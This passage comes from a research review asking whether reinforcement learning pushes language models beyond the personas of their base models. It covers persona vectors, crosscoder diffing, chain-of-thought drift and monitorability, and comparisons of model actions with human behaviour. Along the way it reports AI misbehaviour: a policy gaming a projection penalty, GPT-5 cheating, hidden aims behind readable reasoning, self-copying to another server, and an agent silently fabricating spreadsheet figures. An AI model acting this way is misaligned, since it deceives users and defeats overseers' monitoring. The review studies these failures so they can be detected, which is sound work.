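Nadaf used a different way to extract persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote an answer, then read it twice, first after an instruction that described the writer as reckless and then after one that described the writer as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from what the model had been told about the writer. This gave four directions each for medicine, finance, sport and code. The four directions for a subject span a subspace, which is the set of all their combinations. The subspaces for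 different subjects overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces of the same size. Only 18% of the part they shared overlapped with a matching subspace for writing style.

The subspace also controls behaviour. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice led the model to give misaligned answers to 27.7% of questions on other subjects. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's main direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

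These results fit the idea that narrow training selects a character the model could already represent. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give reckless financial advice, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

For the KL test, Nadaf changed the original model's weights by a small amount ε along directions that earlier fine-tuning on bad advice had used. The loss was the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the changed model's on 64 passages of ordinary length. Close to the original weights, this loss follows

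KL ≈ c × ε^β

For most directions, β is 2. It would be higher if persona barely affected predictions, because the divergence would stay near zero for longer before rising. The measured value was 2.001 for persona directions and 2.002 for random ones. The fitting procedure could have detected a higher value, since it correctly returned 4 for an artificial curve with that exponent. The total of c over the persona directions was 6.92 times the total over the random ones, so changes of the same size produced about seven times as much divergence along persona directions. Nadaf concludes that the loss does depend on the model's disposition.

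KL divergence can therefore detect a change of persona, at least along the directions Nadaf tested. For small changes measured on the same text, KL(base ‖ policy) and KL(policy ‖ base) are almost equal, so the result holds for both. But the divergence grows with the square of the change, so a change a tenth as large produces only a hundredth of the divergence, and a slight shift of character could be hard to distinguish from other effects of training. The size of the divergence also isn't enough to identify its cause, since a random change in the weights about 2.6 times as large would produce the same value.

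The persona directions may also be unusually influential because Nadaf extracted them from models that had already learned to misbehave, and training may favour directions that have large effects on output. Nadaf did not compare them with directions from harmless fine-tuning, which would show whether the factor of seven is specific to persona directions. Nadaf also did not repeat the extraction on a base model, so it is not known whether the subspace comes from pretraining or from later training.

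### Projections under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may raise a score without changing the trait the score is meant to measure. The Stanford project tested whether a persona vector's measurement and a judge's score still change together during this training.

The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in which the user always stated a wrong answer as their own belief. One version of the reward gave a point for a correct answer. A second also subtracted a penalty based on how much a judge thought the response deferred to the user's belief. A third subtracted that penalty and another based on the projection onto the sycophancy vector. The table shows the average changes on 200 new questions after 200 updates.

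| Reward | Change in deference score (0–100) | Change in projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −2.97 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Deference penalty, run 1 | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Deference penalty, run 2 | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| Deference and projection penalties | −1.69 (not significant) | −2.76 |

With the deference penalty, the model was less sycophantic according to the judge but slightly more sycophantic according to the persona vector. When the original model read the trained model's responses, its projection rose by almost the same amount, 0.32 compared with 0.29 for the trained model. The rise therefore came from what the trained model wrote and not from a change in how the network processes text, so the judge and the vector gave conflicting results for the same responses. One reason may be that the judge looked for reasoning that accepted the user's belief, while the vector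 came from instructions to flatter and agree in general.

When the reward included the projection, the policy learned to lower the projection without becoming measurably less deferential. About 27% of the drop came from changes in the network's activations on identical text. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation earned as much reward as cutting the judge's score from 100 to 0, so a smaller weight on the projection might have given a different result.

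The effects are also small. Across questions, the original model's projection had a standard deviation of 2.22, so a rise of 0.29 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. The project covers one model, one trait and one task. Only the deference penalty has a second run, and training started from an instruction-tuned model. Results from other settings differ. Rui Wu and Ruixiang Tang trained small models on coding tasks that the models could pass by exploiting the test environment, and found that activation along a direction for taking shortcuts rose with the behaviour.

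Interfering with a persona direction during training has also failed or backfired in supervised fine-tuning. Nadaf reports that penalizing movement along a trait's direction failed in *Persona Vectors* because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a harmful persona during fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the steering. A persona vector is therefore a more trustworthy measure if it wasn't used in training.

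Some new methods use activation directions during training. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers the policy along a chosen direction while it generates training samples, then rewards correct answers that show more of the corresponding behaviour. A high projection onto the same vector would be expected after such training, so it would reveal little about the model's character.

### Measuring movement out of persona space

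A projection measures how far a model has moved along a known trait. The persona constraint could fail through movement in some other direction that leaves the projection unchanged, as the move from (2, 1) to (6, −2) did.

A complementary measure is the share of the change in activations that lies outside the span of many persona vectors. To calculate it, a researcher extracts vectors for a large set of characters from the base model, then runs the base model and the policy on the same text. If Δ is the difference between their average activations at one layer, and U is a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona vectors, then

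share outside = 1 − ‖UᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here UᵀΔ is the list of projections of Δ onto the vectors in U. For example, suppose Δ has length 10, with a component of length 6 inside the persona space and one of length 8 outside it. The squared lengths are 36 and 64, so 64% of the change lies outside the persona space.

This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because persona vectors span only a small part of the activation space. On average, k random directions in d dimensions capture k/d of any change. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 random directions capture about 2.4%, rarely more than one percentage point above or below that. If 100 persona vectors captured 20% of a policy's change, that would be about eight times the chance level, though 80% of the change would still lie outside their span.

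Random directions are a lenient baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and unrelated concepts can share those high-variance directions. In Nadaf's study, the 18% overlap between persona and style was more than 100 times the chance level. A stricter test would compare the persona vectors with an equal number of vectors for writing style or subject matter.

Most of the change in a model's activations may lie outside persona space even when its character stays the same. Lu and colleagues found that their persona directions explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across ordinary Assistant responses. The rest probably reflects the responses' topics and sentence structure. A large share of a policy's change could therefore lie outside persona space just because the policy learned a new format for tool calls. To allow for this, the researcher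 could measure the share outside for a harmless change, such as fine-tuning the base model to use the same format, and subtract that change before looking at what reinforcement learning added.

Steering can then show what the remaining direction does. If adding it to the base model changes only the layout of the text, it doesn't count against the persona constraint. If adding it makes the base model pursue an aim that no character description can produce, that would be much stronger evidence of a departure from the base model's personas.

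A change inside the span can also break the constraint. The span includes points far beyond any real character, such as one ten times as ruthless as the most ruthless persona in the set. If training only changed the weights on personas, the policy's average activation over its own text would be a weighted average of the personas' averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Fitting such weights is therefore a stricter test than checking the span. As with written descriptions of characters, the researcher has to fix the list of personas in advance, because adding vectors can only reduce the share of the change outside the span, and 4,096 independent vectors would reduce it to zero.

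Training may also distort persona space itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared a Qwen3 model before and after fine-tuning on insecure code by instructing it to play many characters and recording its activations for each. The study measured how many directions the characters differed in, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. If one of them has ten times the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to 3.3. Moving every character by the same amount in a malicious direction would leave the ratio unchanged, but after fine-tuning it was lower, especially in the layers closest to the output. The differences between the characters had become concentrated in fewer directions. There was only one training run for each type of data.

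Reinforcement learning may do something similar. Oh and colleagues found that a judge rated a model trained with RLVR as less convincing at playing a kindergartener than a model trained without it. If training has changed how the characters differ from one another, vectors from the base model may no longer describe the policy's characters accurately. Researchers can check this by extracting the vectors again from the policy and comparing them with the originals.

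### Features the base model lacks

Unlike the persona vector method, a sparse autoencoder finds directions without the researcher first naming a trait. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has a length close to zero in the base model, post-training may have added that feature.

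Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and found that this sign is often misleading. The usual training method penalises the length of every direction, so it can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero when the feature is only weaker in the base model. It can also label a concept as new when the base model represents it with a different combination of features. Many of the 3,176 features that this method identified as exclusive to the chat model showed signs of one of these errors.

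Minder and colleagues checked each feature by finding the multiple of it that best explained the base model's activations. A multiple near zero, relative to the one for the chat model, means the feature really is new. They also trained a crosscoder that limits how many features can be active at once instead of penalising their length, which largely avoided both errors. The remaining new features were easy to interpret and included ones for false information, personal questions to the model, several kinds of refusal, and the markers that separate turns in a chat.

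Marks and colleagues noted that these new features make up less than 1% of the total. Most of those that Minder and colleagues describe could plausibly belong to an extended Assistant persona. But the number of features is a poor guide to their importance, because one new feature active throughout every coding task could affect behaviour more than thousands of rare ones. Reinforcement learning is also not the only difference between the chat version of Gemma and its base.

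*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that standard crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction, overestimating how much two models share when their activations differ substantially. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model, but *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many features in these reserved parts are still shared concepts. Counts of new features can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the method.

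Reinforcement learning seems to add fewer features than SFT. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a crosscoder jointly on a base model, a version after SFT and a version after reinforcement learning. In both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, SFT produced many features found mainly in the SFT version. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer features specific to its version and mostly changed the strength of shared ones. This is the result expected from selection, although sharpening would look much the same.

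Another approach applies the base model's dictionary to the trained model. *SAEPO* (2026) gave the same maths and programming answers to Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after reinforcement learning. Of the 1,000 features most often active before training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also used a fixed dictionary and found that training strengthened formatting features and weakened content features. Some of the features that training weakened most were active when the base model's text broke down, for example into stray characters or endless blank lines.

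But a fixed dictionary has no entries for new features, so they would show up only as activations that the dictionary rebuilds less accurately. In *SAEPO*, the cosine similarity between the real and rebuilt activations fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940 on maths. One minus the square of the similarity gives a rough estimate of the share of the activations left unexplained, which rises from about 8% to 12% or 13% on maths and from about 9% to 10% or 11% on code. The increase may come from ordinary drift in the network, but it would also hide any departure from the base model's personas, so a high overlap among familiar features does not rule one out.

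Marks and colleagues also caution that their own evidence could be biased, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later. Researchers would then find mostly inherited features even if later training had added many others. Researchers have names and examples for inherited features, which tend to represent things people write about, but may have neither for a feature that developed because it increased reward. Searching with a list of human traits makes this bias worse.

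Failing to find a direction is also weak evidence that it is absent. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard method could not extract a direction from a model, but the researchers recovered it by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned version. A less biased search would first rank features by how much reinforcement learning changed them, then try to interpret them. Researchers could then report how much of the total change falls on features they cannot explain.

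## Whether readers can still follow the reasoning text

A chain of thought is easier to examine than a model's activations, since anyone with the text can read it. Reinforcement learning also leaves the model most free here, because the automatic check in RLVR usually covers only the answer. If training moves a model away from anything a human character would write, the change may show up in the reasoning first.

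On hard tasks the reasoning text is also part of the computation. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the written text. The text must carry information the model uses, but not necessarily in a form people can read.

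### Language drift

Language drift occurs when a model's language departs from the way people write. The term comes from older research in which artificial agents had to communicate to earn reward. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues (2020), which Sullivan and Koller describe, the agents played games in which one had to tell another which object it meant, and the meanings of their words shifted.

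*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of that research, distinguishes three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a departure from normal phrasing, which researchers measured by how improbable the text was under a pretrained model. Semantic drift is a change in what words mean. Pragmatic drift occurs when two agents have adapted to each other so closely that a person would misunderstand their messages. Measuring likelihood under the base model can easily miss semantic and pragmatic drift, because a word may still be probable after its meaning has changed.

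Sullivan and Koller define the drift of a policy as

drift = average over prompts x of KL( human text given x ‖ policy's text given x )

where "text" covers both the reasoning and the answer. The human distribution can be specific to a task, such as the way people write out maths problems. Nobody can calculate it, but the theorems only require that it exists.

Like KL(base ‖ policy), drift can be large just because the policy rarely produces some kinds of ordinary text. Suppose people solve a problem with algebra half the time and with a table the other half, and a policy uses a table only once in a million attempts. Its drift is 6.2 nats, although a person could have written every one of its solutions. The reverse divergence, KL(policy ‖ human), is only 0.69 nats. By this definition, a policy that keeps one ordinary persona and drops the rest has drifted a long way.

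### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller first prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. They model an RLVR run as any sequence of checkpoints in which the average reward never falls. They then imagine a policy that always writes the reasoning text people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. This policy earns the highest possible reward. They blend the starting model with this policy, giving the starting model an ever smaller share. The reward never falls below its starting value, so each blend is a permitted result of RLVR, but the probability of everything people normally write shrinks towards zero. Each tenfold cut in the starting model's share adds about 2.3 nats of drift, and the share can be cut any number of times.

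Supervised fine-tuning does limit how far a policy can move from human-like text, because its examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. Sullivan and Koller assume that the policy's cross-entropy with the source of the examples never rises during training, so the KL divergence from that source to the policy never exceeds its starting value. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that every text has some probability under both the human distribution and the source of the examples. Under these assumptions, if the policy gave almost no probability to human-like text, it would also give almost none to text that the examples might contain, which would raise the cross-entropy.

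The limit in the proof is finite but can be very large. It is at least the starting divergence multiplied by the largest ratio of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the examples. If some text is a million times more probable in human writing than in the examples, a starting divergence of 1 nat gives a limit of more than a million nats. The source of the examples may also be far from ordinary language, and a model that imitates unreadable reasoning will learn to write it.

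The last theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a policy can reach. The best possible policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so this policy's drift is infinite. Blending a little of it into the best policy under the cap produces a policy that earns more reward than the best policy under the cap. No policy under the cap can do that, so the blend's drift must exceed the cap.

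This proof works even if the policy's reasoning still reads as if a person wrote it. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a policy answers it correctly 99.99% of the time, with the reasoning people would write for those answers. The policy's drift is about 0.6 nats, all of it from making fewer mistakes. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.23 nats, so greater accuracy alone can increase drift without limit, though very slowly.

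Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can lie entirely in the answers, but they argue that it still counts as a change of language. Human reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer on a problem that most people can't solve, so in their view a policy that kept the same reasoning but gave correct answers would have to be attaching new meanings to it. Their argument overlooks the possibility that the policy writes reasoning that is correct, rare and readable, such as a difficult proof that few people could find but many more could follow.

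None of the theorems shows that drift will happen. Sullivan and Koller note that an SFT run can drift more than an RLVR run on the same task, and that practical training may need very little drift to reach a good score. They also cite *RL's Razor*, which found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If the base model can already do a task, sharpening is enough and the wording doesn't need to change. If it can't, training has to find new behaviour, and nothing in the reward keeps the accompanying language normal.

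### Testing the hypothesis on small models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on the school maths problems of GSM8K. They trained each model with RLVR and with SFT, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in total. Because the models were weak, this easy task could stand in for a new and difficult one.

They could not measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each solution off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models from different families then tried to guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test, the readers were the models from the other four runs with the same base model and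 training method.

The last two columns of the table show the area between the RLVR and SFT curves. A negative area means the RLVR text was harder to follow. The areas show the direction and relative size of the effect and are not percentages.

| Base model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Read by other models | Read by sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
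| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

RLVR taught Llama and Gemma a skill they mostly lacked, and it made their text harder to follow than SFT did. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its reward improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of inventing another question. Its RLVR text was about as easy to follow as its SFT text. SFT made Llama and Gemma more accurate than RLVR did, so Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. The RLVR text was still harder to follow, with gaps of −0.28 for Llama and −0.18 for Gemma.

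Sibling RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at reading one another's reasoning text than sibling SFT runs were. This shows that drift did not lead to a shared new language, and it suggests that each run developed its own patterns. Sullivan and Koller infer that a second model with the same training might not reliably monitor the first.

The researchers also checked that the models were using the text. A model generally became more confident in its answer as it read more of its own reasoning, and less confident when given reasoning about a different problem instead.

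The printed samples are clumsy but readable. One problem asks what John pays a dog groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by RLVR wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", meaning the cost of the grooming, then took off $30 and correctly answered $70. In another sample, Gemma had to add Lily's 50 friends to Amy's, who had 20 more. It falsely stated that Lily had 50 + 50 = 100 friends, then added 20 to get the correct total of 120. Both samples show semantic drift on a small scale, because the model mislabels quantities even though its arithmetic works.

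The experiment supports the hypothesis only weakly, because it includes just one model that sharpened and two that learned something new, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The test also gives higher scores to text that reveals its answer early, so a solution that restates the facts before doing any arithmetic will score worse even if it is equally clear. SFT text imitates human-written solutions, which may be easier for the readers to continue because they have seen many like them. For the persona constraint, a comparison with the base model's own correct solutions would be more useful than one with SFT text, because it would show how much harder reinforcement learning made the reasoning to follow.

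### Reports from large models

An early sign of drift in a large model came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a base model trained directly by reinforcement learning. As Sullivan and Koller recount, its developers reported in 2025 that its reasoning suffered from "poor readability and language mixing", switching between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-thought, so the mixing is only weak evidence that the model had left its personas.

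Later examples are stranger. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, found lines such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above" in GPT-5's reasoning, next to sensible ones such as "Now final code steps". Jose (2025) found unreadable passages within otherwise valid reasoning by several leading models. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, removing those passages made the models perform considerably worse. This may be because the passages contain information that the models use, because deleting part of any text can disrupt what follows, or because extra tokens give a model more computation whatever their content. Replacing the passages with random words of the same total length would help separate these explanations.

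Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has read a great deal of such reasoning through his group's work with OpenAI. In a podcast interview summarised by the Chinese technology writer Techno 之王 (2026) in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, Schoen described words that became far more common during training than they are in normal English, among them "illusions", "vantage", "disclaim" and "marinade". He estimated that these words have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are too vague to interpret the rest of the time. "Craft" was easier to explain, because the model used it when moving from its private reasoning to the message for the user, as in "let's craft message to final".

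Other evidence suggests that such text is uncommon. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and separately on whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer. They checked the grader on text they had deliberately damaged, for example by encoding it, rewriting it in an invented language or imitating the odd style Schoen had reported. Legibility fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. On difficult questions that five reasoning models had answered correctly, average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, scored 99.2%, and no chain of thought scored below 2.

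These results are compatible with Schoen's. Emmons and colleagues tested different models on benchmark questions and left out every wrong answer, because a confused model may write confused text for reasons unrelated to its style. Averaging over whole solutions also gives little weight to a short burst of gibberish. Their rubric would need changes before it could be used to test for personas. It gives 0 to fluent reasoning in a language other than the user's, although many people would write it, and it could give 4 to a clear plan for an aim that no character ever had.

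Oddly worded reasoning can also remain useful to a monitor. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) found that the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI still relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks.

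Since then, developers and evaluators have become more worried about missing reasoning than about unreadable reasoning. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the ability to solve problems without written reasoning to pretraining. Base models with lower perplexity and models with certain architectural changes can solve more problems this way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

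Missing reasoning is poor evidence against the persona constraint. A better base model may need fewer written steps, so a model trained from it may write less for that reason alone. Missing reasoning still makes legibility less informative, because the remaining text covers less of what the model worked out.

### What unreadable reasoning shows about personas

Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may be using the digits to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message counts against the idea that the author is portraying a character. Marks and colleagues use the example to discuss strange mistakes, but it applies equally well to strange reasoning, which may be a character's private notes, a poor imitation of a character's thoughts, or part of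 a computation that belongs to no character.

Jose's finding is evidence against poor imitation if the drop in performance came from losing the passages' content. It doesn't show whether the passages are private notes or a computation with no character behind it, because people's notes are useful to them too.

Schoen favours comparing the reasoning text to notes jotted down on a phone. Abbreviations accumulate because nothing in training requires the reasoning to be standard English. The discussion around *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about the odd wording of OpenAI's o3 model, makes the same comparison and describes the wording as shorthand rather than an alien language. Sullivan and Koller's separate runs developed different habits, which fits this explanation, since people also find each other's shorthand hard to read.

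A milder form of shorthand appears in text meant for users. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They also cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompts alone to make models compress text into a form that models can read but people can't. Models can therefore produce unreadable text without reinforcement learning aimed at it, so unreadability alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning has added something new.

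Strange wording can also express a familiar motive. In one test that Schoen described, a model faced a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The model used "Myself" as a name for the running copy of itself, and reasoned that Myself could betray the other player because the copies would disappear after collecting their reward. Many human characters have betrayed a partner they expected never to see again, so the odd wording of this passage is not evidence of an inhuman goal.

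The persona selection model does not settle the matter, because its prediction depends on whether the network treats the chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking. Schoen observed that if a user asks the model why it kept writing "illusions", it sincerely replies that it never used the word. Techno 之王 concludes that the character in the reasoning may differ from the one users meet. A simpler explanation is that many systems delete earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model can't see what it wrote. Researchers could repeat the question with the reasoning left in place. If the model then recognised the words as its own and explained them consistently, it would be more plausible that the reasoning and the replies come from one character.

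Translation would be a more direct test. A researcher could rewrite the odd passages in plain English, return them to the model and let it continue. If the model solved as many problems and made the same choices as before, only the wording was strange, and the researcher could score the translation against character descriptions, as described earlier for ordinary text. If performance dropped, the translation would have missed something. Translators tend to find sense even where there is none, so at least two should work separately and compare their versions. They might well disagree about words that Schoen could not interpret two-thirds of the time.

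The base model can also serve as a reader. It might give a new use of "marinade" a probability of one in 100,000 the first time, which is a surprisal of 11.5 nats. If the trained model uses the word consistently, the base model should learn the usage from context, and the surprisal might fall to 3 nats after a few pages. It would fall in a similar way for human shorthand that the base model has never seen. Reasoning that stayed improbable however much of it was in the base model's context would be harder to explain as one character's notes, though frequent changes of subject could also keep the text improbable.

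### Why readable reasoning is also ambiguous

If developers train a model to write readable reasoning, its readability shows little about how reinforcement learning would otherwise have changed the text. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* found that many developers of openly released models do not state how much they optimise the reasoning text. The four companies in METR's 2026 assessment told METR that they had not intentionally trained reasoning to look legible. This makes their models' readable reasoning better evidence that ordinary language survives strong reinforcement learning. But rewarding clear answers could still make the reasoning clearer unintentionally, because the same network writes both.

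Efficiency may also keep reasoning readable. One argument in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* is that companies and good training methods will tend to move away from inhuman reasoning as long as it works less well than English. If so, the text would stay readable because English works well for the network, whatever its goals are.

OpenAI found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over what appears in its reasoning. This can also weaken the evidence, because a model with enough control could keep its reasoning ordinary while pursuing an aim it doesn't mention there.

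Readable reasoning can also have little connection with the answer. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model said in its reasoning that the sum was correct, but it began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found nothing unusual. The researchers suspect that the network was portraying an Assistant who is good at arithmetic but also tends to answer "No" to such questions.

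Further training may repair reasoning that has become less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying more information about the model's own output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression in one, training against a monitor in another and fine-tuning on artificial documents in the third. The result is some reason to doubt Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that better monitoring must reduce performance, although their theorem concerns the highest possible reward, which no practical run reaches. The chain of thought could also carry information about the output in a private code, so a higher score on this objective would not guarantee that people could read the text.

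## Whether the choices and roles look human

Researchers can compare a model's actions with human behaviour even if its reasoning is missing or unreadable. One method is to show judges a record of actions without telling them whether a model or a person took them. The judges rate how plausible it is that a person, or a familiar kind of character, would have acted this way. They also rate records of real people in the same situations, which shows how often they find ordinary human behaviour odd.

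This differs from a Turing test, in which the judge tries to tell a machine from a person. A policy can be easy to tell apart from most people and still act like one of them. Suppose a judge sees one action by the coding agent with the failing test, and has to guess whether it came from a policy P or from the base model Q. If both are equally likely, the best possible judge is right with probability

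accuracy = 1/2 + 1/4 × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

This figure is about 82% for the policy identical to the deferential persona 2, even though that policy only plays an existing character. It is only 60% for the policy that rewrites tests a quarter of the time, which no mixture of the two personas can match. The judges should therefore decide whether anyone would plausibly act as the policy does, not whether most people would.

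They also need to see many actions by the same policy. Rewriting one test is plausible, since both engineers rewrite 5% of failing tests. Out of 20 failing tests, the policy would rewrite about five. An engineer with a 5% rate would rewrite five or more in only about one of every 400 sets of 20.

The result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. A security engineer takes precautions that a panel of students might find bizarre, so the people in the comparison should know the job. They should also have the same instructions and tools as the model.

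Fictional and AI characters also have to count, because the persona constraint covers any character the base model can play. If only real people counted, the Assistant would fail as soon as it mentioned being an AI. But counting every fictional character means that a model that secretly copies itself to another server passes, because many machines in science fiction do this. Judges can therefore record which kind of character they had in mind, since conduct that is plausible only for a rogue machine in a novel may satisfy the constraint without being reassuring.

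Skill can distort the ratings too. A model that finishes two days of work in four minutes looks inhuman whatever its aims are. Judges can assess skill and character separately by answering whether a person could have done this and whether a person with the necessary skill would have wanted to.

### Goals that people and models choose

Most tests give a model a goal and measure how well it does. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals and, without using judges, compared the choices with those of 175 people.

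The task was a game about brewing potions. On each turn the player picked one of six potions, chose two or four ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. Some recipes contained clues to others. After some practice, players had 144 turns in which they could freely choose the potion, followed by a surprise test on every recipe and on two new potions. Human players received no extra reward for learning recipes, so what they tried to learn was largely up to them.

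GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur (a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments) each played a text version of the game 50 times. People got 40% of recipes right during the game and 64% on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test, because they tended to repeat a recipe that already worked. People moved through the potions in regular cycles and often tested combinations of ingredients in the order shown on the screen. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar cycles, and no model tested ingredients as people did.

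The researchers also calculated the distance from each model run to the most similar person, and from each person to the most similar other person, after scaling each measure by how much people varied on it. For all five models, the runs were significantly further from their nearest human than people were from theirs. This is closer to measuring distance from a set of personas than comparing averages is, since a model that copied one unusual participant would be very near a human.

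But 175 people are a small sample of the characters a base model can play. A bored participant might find one working recipe and repeat it until the session ends, even if nobody in this group did. Some of the differences also have little to do with aims. For example, most of the models favoured whichever potion was listed first, but people did not.

Asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as people barely helped. The researchers described the conditions of the original experiment and told the models that they were university students taking part. The effects were small and inconsistent, and Gemini became less repetitive than the real participants. The models may be unable to play an ordinary participant, or they may have needed a more specific prompt, such as one with a detailed life story.

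The main result held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, and when GPT-5.4 played the on-screen version that people had used. In a separate experiment on choosing goals, most models again differed from people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had biases similar to people's.

These results do not show that reinforcement learning caused the differences, because the study did not include a base model. Centaur's choices also differed from people's, even though its developers trained it specifically to imitate participants in experiments. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers could run the same game on successive checkpoints of an open model. For the base model, they could format the game as the transcript of a participant's session.

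### How agents and people do the same job

Whether a model's actions look human also depends on how closely one examines them. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers and four AI agents on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo. The raw records would have been easy to tell apart, since the average human record contained 981 actions and the average agent record 34, partly because a person types a phrase at a time while an agent writes a whole file at once.

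The researchers therefore used a language model to condense each record into a list of steps with a stated purpose and match the steps across lists. They then corrected the matches by hand. People and agents shared 83.0% of steps, almost always in the same order. People who worked without AI shared about as many with each other (84.0%).

At the next level of detail the similarity mostly disappeared. The agents matched 34.9% of the finer steps of people who wrote programs for the task, but only 7.1% of those of people who didn't. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, where people used tools such as PowerPoint. This is a difference in method, not obviously in aims. People also depart from the usual human steps when their tools change. Those who handed whole tasks to an AI and checked its work had only a 40.3% match with people working alone, far below the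 agents' match at the coarser level.

The study also shows how a blinded comparison could miss fabrication. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. In cases like these, the condensed list often repeated the user's instruction to extract the data, so a judge who saw only the list would have rated the conduct as normal. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that training may reinforce such behaviour if the reward depends only on whether a finished product exists. But people also invent figures to meet a deadline, so the behaviour could still belong to a familiar character. These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may fabricate less or hide it better.

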